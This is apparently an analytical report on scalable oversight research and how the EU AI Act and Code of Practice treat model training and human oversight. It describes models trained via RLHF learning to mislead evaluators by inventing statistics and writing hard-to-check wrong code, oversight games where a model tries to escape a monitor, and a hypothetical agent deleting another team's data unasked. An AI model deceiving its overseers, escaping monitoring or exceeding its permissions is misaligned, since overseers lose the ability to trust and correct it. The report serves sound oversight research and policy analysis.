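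Debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of the five pairs. In one of those three, the gain was 7 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt. Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairs. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and right answers about as often as before. In the formula from the tax example, b fell while a hardly changed, so training on these verdicts would reward accuracy more.

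In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking once a critic joined. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on debate for harder ones.

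Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative in which two adviser models resolve their disagreements step by step and the judge checks the agreement they reach. The weakest model judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A judge who relies on agreement also has no protection if both advisers make the same mistake.

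### Debates judged by people

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiments. People who could consult an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without help. The participants' main limitation was a lack of knowledge, and they had to notice the model's errors on their own because no other model pointed them out.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions judge claims more accurately. They recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. Each participant gave an initial answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a lone GPT-4o adviser, and then answered again. The models had an information advantage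 because they could use reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with the lone adviser.

The lone adviser did the most harm to people who were right at the start. When it argued against a correct answer, participants kept that answer only 49% of the time. Debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2 percentage points among participants who accepted the scientific consensus, but only 4.7 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance. The evidence for debate's advantage is therefore weaker for people whose prior beliefs are more likely to mislead them.

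Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) extended this work to ten less familiar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. About half of the participants in each experiment started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A lone adviser made no significant difference.

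An accuracy of 57.6% is not high, since guessing would give 50%. If a developer trained a model on these verdicts, more than two in five labels would be wrong. Combining the verdicts of several people helped more. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all verdicts.

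Carro and colleagues also gave debates from the same set of topics to model judges, which mostly gained little.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
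| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The comparison is less damaging to model judges than the paper's title suggests. The commercial models already answered most questions correctly before the debates, so they had little room to improve, while the people started below chance because the researchers had deliberately recruited many who held false beliefs. The result for Gemma, a small open model, is more worrying because reading the debates reduced its accuracy to roughly chance.

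Rahman and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about model judges. Models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged the COVID-19 claims correctly 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Whether a model can replace a human judge probably depends on the model and on what it already knows about the subject. None of the experiments with human judges used the judges' verdicts to train the debaters.

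### When the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as models become more capable than their overseers. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of games. Models of different strengths played four games, either as the overseer or as the opponent trying to get past it. In the debate game, the overseer judged two debaters without seeing the source text. In the others, villagers looked for a hidden killer, an auditor looked for malicious functions in code, and a monitor tried to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company. No humans played, and the models were not trained on the results.

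The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest opponent were 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden killer game, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape game. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

These estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Stages do not always help, and they work best in games where the overseer has a built-in advantage. Suppose the opponent is 400 points stronger. If the game favours neither side, the overseer wins 9% of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points each, it wins each step 24% of the time and both steps only 6% of the time. If the game favours the overseer, so that the overseer beats an equally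 capable opponent 91% of the time, it wins 50% of the time in one step. With two steps, it wins each step 76% of the time and both steps 58% of the time.

The figures are rough, partly because Engels and colleagues extrapolated from fitted curves and had to tell the models to misbehave. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. They also treated the stages as independent, although a model that got past the first check could sabotage the next one. Still, the malicious code game shows how a growing gap in ability can hurt the overseer. Stronger models won more often, mainly because more of their malicious code worked, while overseers improved only slowly.

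Weak-to-strong experiments study the capability gap between supervisor and model during training. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that large models trained on a smaller model's labels consistently did better than the smaller model, but usually worse than large models trained on correct labels. As the large model's size increased, the share of the gap recovered between these two levels of performance grew on language tasks but fell on chess puzzles. The steady decline reported in *Co-Supervised Learning* is therefore not a general rule, and neither pattern can simply be projected onto models far more capable than people.

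### What AI companies are known to use

Bodkin and colleagues claim that no leading AI company has documented using these protocols in production. This seems plausible as long as plain AI feedback does not count as one of the protocols. Elasky and colleagues write that developers rely heavily on expert labels, model ratings or both to train models on tasks that are hard to check automatically, such as creative writing. They cite Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, as an example.

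Plain AI feedback does not help a judge that cannot tell whether an answer is right. Kenton and colleagues trained a model with this method, and it learned to impersonate its judge. Debate is supposed to improve on plain AI feedback, which is the form of AI supervision known to be in use.

Google DeepMind has come closest to using debate in production, since Kenton and colleagues work there and trained a large, capable model in full. But they describe the work as an early experiment and do not say that any Gemini product was trained this way. They think that, with current methods, a model trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what it can say.

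Companies publish few details of how they train their models, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none exist. Critique would be the easiest method to adopt without outsiders noticing, because a company would only have to show its raters a model's comments on each answer.

AI companies use models to check other models' work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, about how Anthropic develops software with AI agents. He describes automatic reviews and controls on what the agents receive, with people intervening only in exceptional cases. Such reviews may find many bugs, but they replace a person's judgement, while debate and critique are meant to improve it. The reviews also happen while agents write code, and they affect training only if the company uses them as a training signal.

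### The cost in judge time and compute

The few published figures on how much human time oversight takes come from experiments, not routine use. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges took about 11 minutes per task on average, whether they heard a debate or a single adviser. At that rate, 10,000 verdicts would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If a developer kept only the most confident 28% of verdicts, as in the analysis by Carro and colleagues, each verdict kept would take about 40 minutes of judging. Recruiting judges also takes time. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 participants.

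Shorter debates would take less time to judge. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words, so participants read at most about 600 words, which might take three minutes. Debates that short may leave out detail a judge needs, a drawback Kenton and colleagues also saw in restricting their critic.

When the judge is a model, the main resource needed is compute. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate took more training steps than ordinary AI feedback to reach its best accuracy. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and only about half of each batch of training examples went to solving problems. To keep the two roles stable, they cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter. Separate models for the two roles would have doubled the memory needed. They do not report how much compute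 the extra training used in total.

Arcadia Alignment spent about $500 per question on model calls, plus about $3 on the judge. The model calls cost this much because the researchers were studying debate and generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, about 52,500 calls in all. At about one cent per call, using debate with a single solution, critique and reply would cost about three cents. Eleven minutes of a person's time at $15 an hour would cost $2.75, nearly a hundred times as much.

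A developer may not need the solver's reply to the critique either. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, a single critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate, and further rounds made no measurable difference. They did not test whether this is also true in training. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the weakened judge did better when the solver could answer its critic.

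## What EU law says about how models are trained

No EU rule requires a company to use scalable oversight. The term does not appear in the AI Act or in the part of the Code of Practice that deals with the most capable models. Several provisions do regulate the data companies use for training, what they must document about their training methods, and which risks they must reduce. The duty to reduce risks is worded so broadly that a regulator might read it as covering how a company supervises training.

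### Training before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before the provider places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (Recital 25). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, takes it to cover both pre-training and post-training before any deployment. The Act therefore does not regulate whether a company's raters can judge the answers they compare from a model that nobody uses yet.

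Even under the exclusion, other EU law, such as data protection law, applies during training. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the vendor of the hiring tool could not rely on it to try out an unfinished version on real applicants.

The exclusion also matters less once the company releases the model, because some duties then cover how the company developed it. A company cannot document its training process properly if it kept no records during training.

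### Data and feedback in high-risk systems

Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train high-risk AI systems. It lists labelling and annotation among the practices a provider must manage. It also requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors, which include wrong labels.

Suppose the vendor fine-tunes its language model on 2,000 old applications. Two experienced recruiters have each labelled every application as suitable or unsuitable, and they disagree on 300. If every application has a right answer, one recruiter is wrong each time they disagree, so at least 300 of their 4,000 labels (7.5%) are wrong. The vendor would find it hard to defend these labels under Article 10 without at least asking a third recruiter to settle the disagreements.

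That is ordinary quality control for work that people can judge. Scalable oversight becomes relevant when all three recruiters would make the same mistake, and Article 10 prescribes no remedy for that. The vendor could argue that nobody could have produced better labels. A regulator might reply that a critic model would have helped the recruiters, but the regulator would need evidence that critics improve judgements of job applications.

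Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems, so a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells it to the vendor does not have to meet the article's requirements for the preference data it collected from raters. It is less clear how far the vendor is responsible for the data used to train a model it bought, and the vendor usually cannot inspect that data.

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' future input, and address any such feedback loops.

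For example, the vendor might retrain its tool every month on the recruiters' invitations. Recruiters mostly read the top of the list, so an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked 300th rarely gets an invitation. The missing invitation then enters the training data as evidence that she was unsuitable. To break the loop, the vendor could have recruiters assess a random sample of low-ranked applications and train on those assessments as well.

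In this case the human overseer's decisions also become a training signal. But Article 15(4) targets biased feedback loops, not the overseer's competence. If recruiters read every application carefully and still misjudge the technical ones, their decisions are a poor training signal even without a feedback loop.

### What providers must document

According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, all providers of general-purpose models must document their training and testing process and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI sets the minimum content, which includes the training methods, the main design choices and what the provider designed the model to optimise for. If a company trained its model on human preferences, an accurate entry would explain that the model learned to score well on a prediction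 of what raters like.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe, where applicable, their adversarial testing and their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" (Better Regulation, *Annex XI*, 2024). A company that used debate or plain ratings would have to describe its method, but choosing either one would not breach the Annex.

The vendor of the hiring tool gets different information. Article 53 entitles companies that build on a general-purpose model to documentation that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. This documentation does not have to cover who rated the answers.

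The Commission can amend Annex XI to keep up with technological developments through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. It could use this power to require providers to explain how they checked that their judges were competent. Providers would then have to disclose more, but the amendment would not restrict how they train their models.

### The duty to mitigate systemic risk

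The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission is reviewing this threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

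Recital 110 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including unintended problems of control relating to a model's alignment with human intent. This is the closest the Act comes to the subject of alignment research, but recitals impose no duties.

The binding duties are in Article 55. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the development, marketing or use of these models. The article mentions the state of the art only for evaluation, so providers have more freedom in choosing their mitigations.

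The reference to development seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which excludes development before release from the Act. One way to reconcile them is to read the duty as starting when the provider releases the model and then covering risks that arose earlier. On this reading, if training taught a model to deceive its judges, the provider would have to deal with that deception after release. A company that never released the model would have no such duty.

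### What the Code of Practice covers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explains in its Safety and Security chapter how providers can meet Article 55. According to the recitals, the chapter covers only models with systemic risk, not AI systems, although providers must consider how the surrounding software affects a model's risks. The recitals also state that providers should manage risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release.

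In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs say they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

The phrase "scalable oversight" does not occur anywhere in the chapter. The word "oversight" does, in several senses.

| Where | What "oversight" means there |
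|---|---|
| Measure 7.1, on reports to the AI Office | Use of the provider's model to oversee other models, which the provider must report |
| Measure 8.1, on company responsibilities | Supervision of risk management by a board or committee |
| Appendix 1, on model capabilities | "Human oversight" that a model may be able to evade |
| Appendix 1, on a model's circumstances | The "level of human oversight", with the model's degree of autonomy as an example |
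| Glossary, on deception | Checks that a model undermines, for instance by deliberately doing badly in a test |
| Glossary, on valid evaluations | Checks that a model may try to evade while evaluators test it |

Appendix 1 lists the level of human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk, along with factors such as access to tools and the number of users. A model that works unchecked for hours may be riskier than the same model answering single questions. Providers must consider this when they identify risks, but the appendix does not require an overseer or set a minimum level of oversight. It also uses the term more broadly than Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems.

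Measure 7.1 comes closest to addressing scalable oversight. If a company uses its model as a critic or judge while training another model, it must mention this in the Model Report, the safety report that signatories send to the AI Office for each model. Under Measure 7.3, the report must also describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. Neither measure sets a quality standard for the critic or judge.

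The chapter does not name scalable oversight, and it does not describe it in other words either. No measure deals with training on tasks whose results people cannot judge, and none mentions debate, critique or amplification.

Measure 5.1 requires providers to put appropriate safety mitigations in place. Some of its examples involve training, such as filtering harmful material out of the training data or fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. Others do not, such as monitoring inputs and outputs, giving access to vetted users first, or providing safety tools to other companies. The remaining examples are more experimental, and include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour and defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards.

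Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests rarely needs scalable oversight. A rater who knows no chemistry can tell whether a model has declined to explain how to make a nerve agent. She would have much more trouble judging whether a model's long safety analysis omits something important.

That kind of judgement matters more for loss of control, one of four systemic risks that every signatory has to identify. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The drafters took recital 110 into account in choosing these risks, so its reference to alignment has some practical effect.

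The signatory then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must define tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model, and then assess the risk again. Better supervision during training could be one of these safeguards, but so could monitoring the model in use.

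### Could the state of the art come to include scalable oversight?

Signatories to the Code recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond what most providers already do. A training method could therefore arguably count as state of the art before any company used it in a product.

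The text also leaves room for new methods. Measure 5.1 gives only examples, and one of them covers emerging mitigations. Signatories must interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk and review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after release. If several studies had shown by 2029 that debate reliably stops models from learning to deceive their judges, a company that still relied on raters who could not judge the work might have trouble explaining why its mitigations were appropriate. It would already have had to describe the limitations of those mitigations in its Model Report.

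Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but does not specify how. Under the Code's definition, an "appropriate" measure must be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and it can follow either best practice or the state of the art. The Code's recitals also allow alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A company worried about loss of control could argue that close monitoring and limited access protect the public better than a training method that researchers are still testing.

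The Code is also voluntary. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of compliance. The Code's definition of the state of the art would not bind such a provider, although the Commission might still use it as a benchmark.

The argument that the law lets providers choose the method is currently stronger, partly because there is still little evidence that scalable oversight works. A regulator could hardly call debate necessary when no leading company has documented using it in production.

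Evaluation may be a more promising route, because Article 55's evaluation requirement does refer to the state of the art. Suppose a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the assessors cannot tell whether the model's laboratory instructions would work. They might score a dangerous answer as harmless. The Code requires evaluation results to be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, and mentions labelling bias among human annotators as a problem to avoid. If a critic model demonstrably helped assessors spot working instructions, a regulator could argue that a rigorous evaluation should use one.

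Even here, the Code relies first on human expertise. Evaluation teams need relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years of work in the field, and signatories must usually also bring in independent external evaluators. This works while some experts can still judge the results, but the Code has no specific plan for when they can't.

A revised Code could add scalable oversight to the examples in Measure 5.1 without a new Act, and the chairs recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could also cover it. Either change would probably still leave providers some choice, since the listed examples are optional and a standard is only one way to comply.

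### Models used only inside a laboratory

A company may keep its most capable model for its own staff, and the Act's definitions leave it unclear whether such a model is covered. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, "putting into service" includes a provider's own use, but only of an AI system. The rules for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A company that only uses its model internally may not be supplying it in this sense.

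Recital 97 partly fills this gap. A company that builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. There is an exception for models used only in internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

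Applied to an unreleased model, these rules give roughly the following results.

| How the company uses the model | Do the rules for general-purpose models apply? |
|---|---|
| Researchers train and test it, and nobody uses it for other work | No, under Article 2(8) |
| Staff in Paris use it in a process essential to a product for customers | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| Staff in Paris use it for office work that affects nobody's rights | Only if it has systemic risk |
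| Staff in California use it, and it never reaches the EU | Probably not |
| The company built it and put it into service solely for scientific research | No, under Article 2(6) |

These answers are uncertain because recital 97 is not binding and the Court of Justice could prefer the narrower wording of the definitions. Apollo Research also finds it unclear how the law applies to general-purpose models used internally. The fourth case is probably the most important in practice, since many leading laboratories are in the United States.

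A model that only helps to train other models is particularly hard to classify. Suppose a company builds a critic to help its raters and never sells it. The critic is used every day, but only to develop another model. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The company would probably rely on that exclusion. If it succeeded, the Act would not directly cover one of the main tools of scalable oversight.

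The Code goes a little further. Signatories must consider the models they are developing or using when they write their safety frameworks, and must decide whether risks are acceptable before they proceed with development or use. But the Code is a means of complying with Article 55, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could enforce these commitments for a model the Act does not cover.

### What the Commission can enforce

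Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the provision on fines has applied only since 2 August 2026 (EduVerse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's trade-press article *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

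The AI Office can ask a provider for documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts issues a qualified alert about systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can also start a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing and safeguards before it requests access to the model.

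*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the European Commission to request access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and it can have the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot track the evaluation.

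If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to mitigate it. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

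The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for high-risk systems. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, withholds documents or access, or fails to carry out measures the Commission has requested. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

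The Commission takes Code commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine, but breaking a commitment is not listed as a separate ground for one. Following the Code is not a complete defence, because it does not count as conclusive evidence of compliance.

Suppose a company trained a model on verdicts from raters who could not judge its work, and the model learned to hide its mistakes. The Commission could not fine the company merely for failing to use debate. It could examine the training documentation, test the model for deception and, if it found a serious systemic risk, require the company to reduce it. The company might retrain the model with better supervision, propose monitoring or restrict access. If the Commission insisted on a particular training method, the company could challenge the decision in court, where judges would have to decide how far the Commission's power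 to require mitigation extends.

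## How a system can meet one kind of oversight and fail the other

### A well-equipped overseer and a badly trained model

The bank that uses the hiring tool now wants to recruit a specialist in credit risk models. The vendor and the bank have taken Article 14 seriously, so the recruiter is trained, has enough time, and can reorder the list or turn off the ranking.

The problem lies in the tool's language model. To train it, the model company had raters compare written assessments of people's technical work, but few of the raters knew the fields concerned. They could not tell whether a statistical method was sound, so they mostly preferred assessments that read well and sounded certain, and the model learned to write that way. It now ranks one applicant third and praises her rigour, although her fashionable method is unsuitable. It ranks another applicant 60th because his method is dull,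 even though it is correct.

On the usual reading of Article 14, this tool complies. The recruiter can move the 60th applicant to the top but sees no reason to, because she does not know credit risk either, and the assessments resemble the ones that persuaded the raters. As a result, the better applicant never gets an interview. Another button on the recruiter's screen would change nothing, but a critic model might have helped the raters notice bad methods during training.

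Other parts of the Act could still expose the fault. The vendor has to test the tool's accuracy, and would probably find the weakness by comparing its rankings with the judgments of credit risk specialists, but not with those of other recruiters, who would tend to make the same mistakes as the raters. The bank could also ask a specialist to help oversee the tool for this post, since Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence.

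### A well-trained model that nobody oversees

Suppose a laboratory trains a research model through debate, and the model remains accurate on problems with known answers. The laboratory's own researchers use it to design experiments and run them on a shared computer cluster. The model never becomes part of a high-risk system, so Article 14 does not apply.

Nobody watches the model at work, and the only way to stop it is to shut down the whole cluster. One night it plans a sensible experiment and, to make room for the results, deletes data that another team needed. The debates had rewarded good answers to research questions but had not covered what the model does with other people's files. A rule that a person must approve deletions would have prevented the loss, even if that person didn't understand the experiment.

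A debate-trained model can still give wrong answers. Even the best one in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues got about a quarter of the test problems wrong. Researchers who know that a model learned through debate may check it less, although the training gives them little evidence about whether any single answer is correct.

If a hospital supplier later built this model into a high-risk triage system, the system would have to meet Article 14 from the beginning. The supplier could mention the debate training in its risk assessment as a reason to expect fewer errors, but it would still have to give nurses a way to interpret, override and stop the system.

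### Training that makes errors harder to catch

Neither kind of oversight guarantees the other, but training can affect how well people oversee a system in use, because it shapes the outputs they read. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes more convincing.

The researchers used a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run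 it on their own tests. The researchers knew the correct answers. They sampled 250 questions per task and compared outputs from before and after the training, without telling the evaluators which was which.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

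| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

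Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. In one reading setting, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were still putting in effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model became better at defending wrong answers. It invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative, or picked out misleading fragments of the passage. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its wrong programs were harder to read, and many passed every test the evaluators thought of. When the researchers rewarded the model for truly correct outputs instead, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled evaluators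 far less often.

An overseer who performed like the programming evaluators would let through about 15 of 50 wrong outputs before the training and about 24 after it. If 5% of outputs are wrong, she would cancel out the benefit of the errors she caught by spoiling about 3.7% of the correct outputs before the training, but only 2.7% after it.

These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that Wen and colleagues had cut the reading passages so short during training that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passages. When a model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot check it, the model can improve its score only by becoming more persuasive.

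They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the higher reward now reflected better answers. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the original result seems fragile. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators cannot check long sources, but the paper had not mentioned it.

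Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut short, a less severe flaw. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the study shows how strong this incentive is in ordinary training.

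That criticism matters less for the hiring tool than for RLHF in general, because the tool's raters really could not check the assessments they compared. The effect therefore plausibly runs in the same direction there, but its size may be quite different. The tool's model could read whole CVs, so it could also earn approval for correct assessments whenever the raters noticed they were correct.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, add that training which rewards a model for escaping oversight can weaken human oversight once the model is in use.

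### Critiques and debates as tools for the overseer

Techniques from scalable oversight could also help overseers. Article 14(4)(c), on interpreting outputs correctly, mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", and critiques or debates could be among them. The vendor could add a critic model that reads each CV and the tool's assessment and lists possible mistakes. For the applicant in third place, one objection might be that she tested her model on data she had used to build it. The recruiter could find the passage in the CV and ask a colleague in the risk department whether this matters.

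Such an objection may be more useful than the tool's own explanation, which tends to justify the ranking. Debate would add a reply, with one model arguing for inviting the applicant and another against, but it would take more of the recruiter's time. At three minutes each, 400 debates would take 20 hours, so the vendor might offer them only for the 30 applicants closest to the cut-off, which would take an hour and a half.

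Strictly speaking, interpreting an output means understanding its meaning, while a critique assesses whether it is right, so critiques fit the other abilities in Article 14(4) at least as well, particularly detecting anomalies and deciding to disregard an output. The vendor would lose little by naming the wrong ability, because it has to support all of them anyway.

The greater danger is that the critic has the same weakness as the tool. If the same raters trained it, it may have learned to make objections that sound expert to non-experts, which could persuade the recruiter to reject correct rankings. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested methods of assisting evaluators on errors that mislead people, and named the critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. A vendor could run such a test by collecting wrong rankings that recruiters have accepted and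 checking how many of them recruiters reject once they can read the critiques.

### Whether a person is still doing the overseeing

Suppose the critic reads all 400 applications and flags 40 rankings as doubtful, and the recruiter looks only at those. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, and it is debatable whether she still provides it.

The argument that the recruiter does oversee the system starts from the wording of Article 14, which expects providers to supply "appropriate human-machine interface tools". Article 26 also tells deployers to give overseers the necessary support, which could include software. A nurse who responds to an insulin pump's alarm is overseeing the pump, even though a machine determined the timing. Without the critic, the recruiter might have read only the top 20 applications. Remy Wehrung goes further in a reply to Thokozile Phiri's *Human Oversight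 Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum. He suggests that people need not carry out every oversight activity themselves, and that automated systems could check whether human oversight remains available and effective.

On the other hand, deciding which cases deserve attention is itself a judgement. If the tool has misranked 20 applicants and the critic flags 14 of them, even a skilled recruiter cannot correct the other six, because she never looks at them. She may also be unable to evaluate the critic's objections. She is then passing on one system's assessment of another, and it is hard to say that she has the competence Article 26 requires. Mototsugu Shiraki replied to Wehrung that an AI monitor can verify that an oversight step took place but cannot supply the reasoning behind a person's decision. These forum comments have no legal authority, and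 the question has attracted little other discussion.

Article 14 does not require people to inspect every output, so using software to select cases cannot in itself disqualify the arrangement. The test should be whether the recruiter can disagree with the critic and act on her own conclusion. She needs to see the original CV and assessment as well as the objection, know enough to reject a bad objection, and have access to the cases the critic passed over. Reading a random sample of those cases, as with the low-ranked applications, would help her judge how reliable the critic is.

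The law is clearer on remote biometric identification. An AI checker cannot replace the second person whom Article 14(5) requires. Both people could presumably use AI assistance, but if they use the same software, it might lead them to the same mistakes.

### Could Article 14 require training for overseeability?

There is a serious argument that the hiring tool's badly trained model puts it in breach of Article 14, although the discussion so far has treated the tool as compliant. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces the requirement that high-risk systems be "designed and developed" so that natural persons can effectively oversee them, and training is part of development. The interface tools come after the word "including", so they are one means among others. "Effectively" describes a result, which a provider could fail to achieve even with every interface tool in place.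 If training has made a system's errors so convincing that overseers cannot recognise them, the provider has arguably not developed a system that people can effectively oversee.

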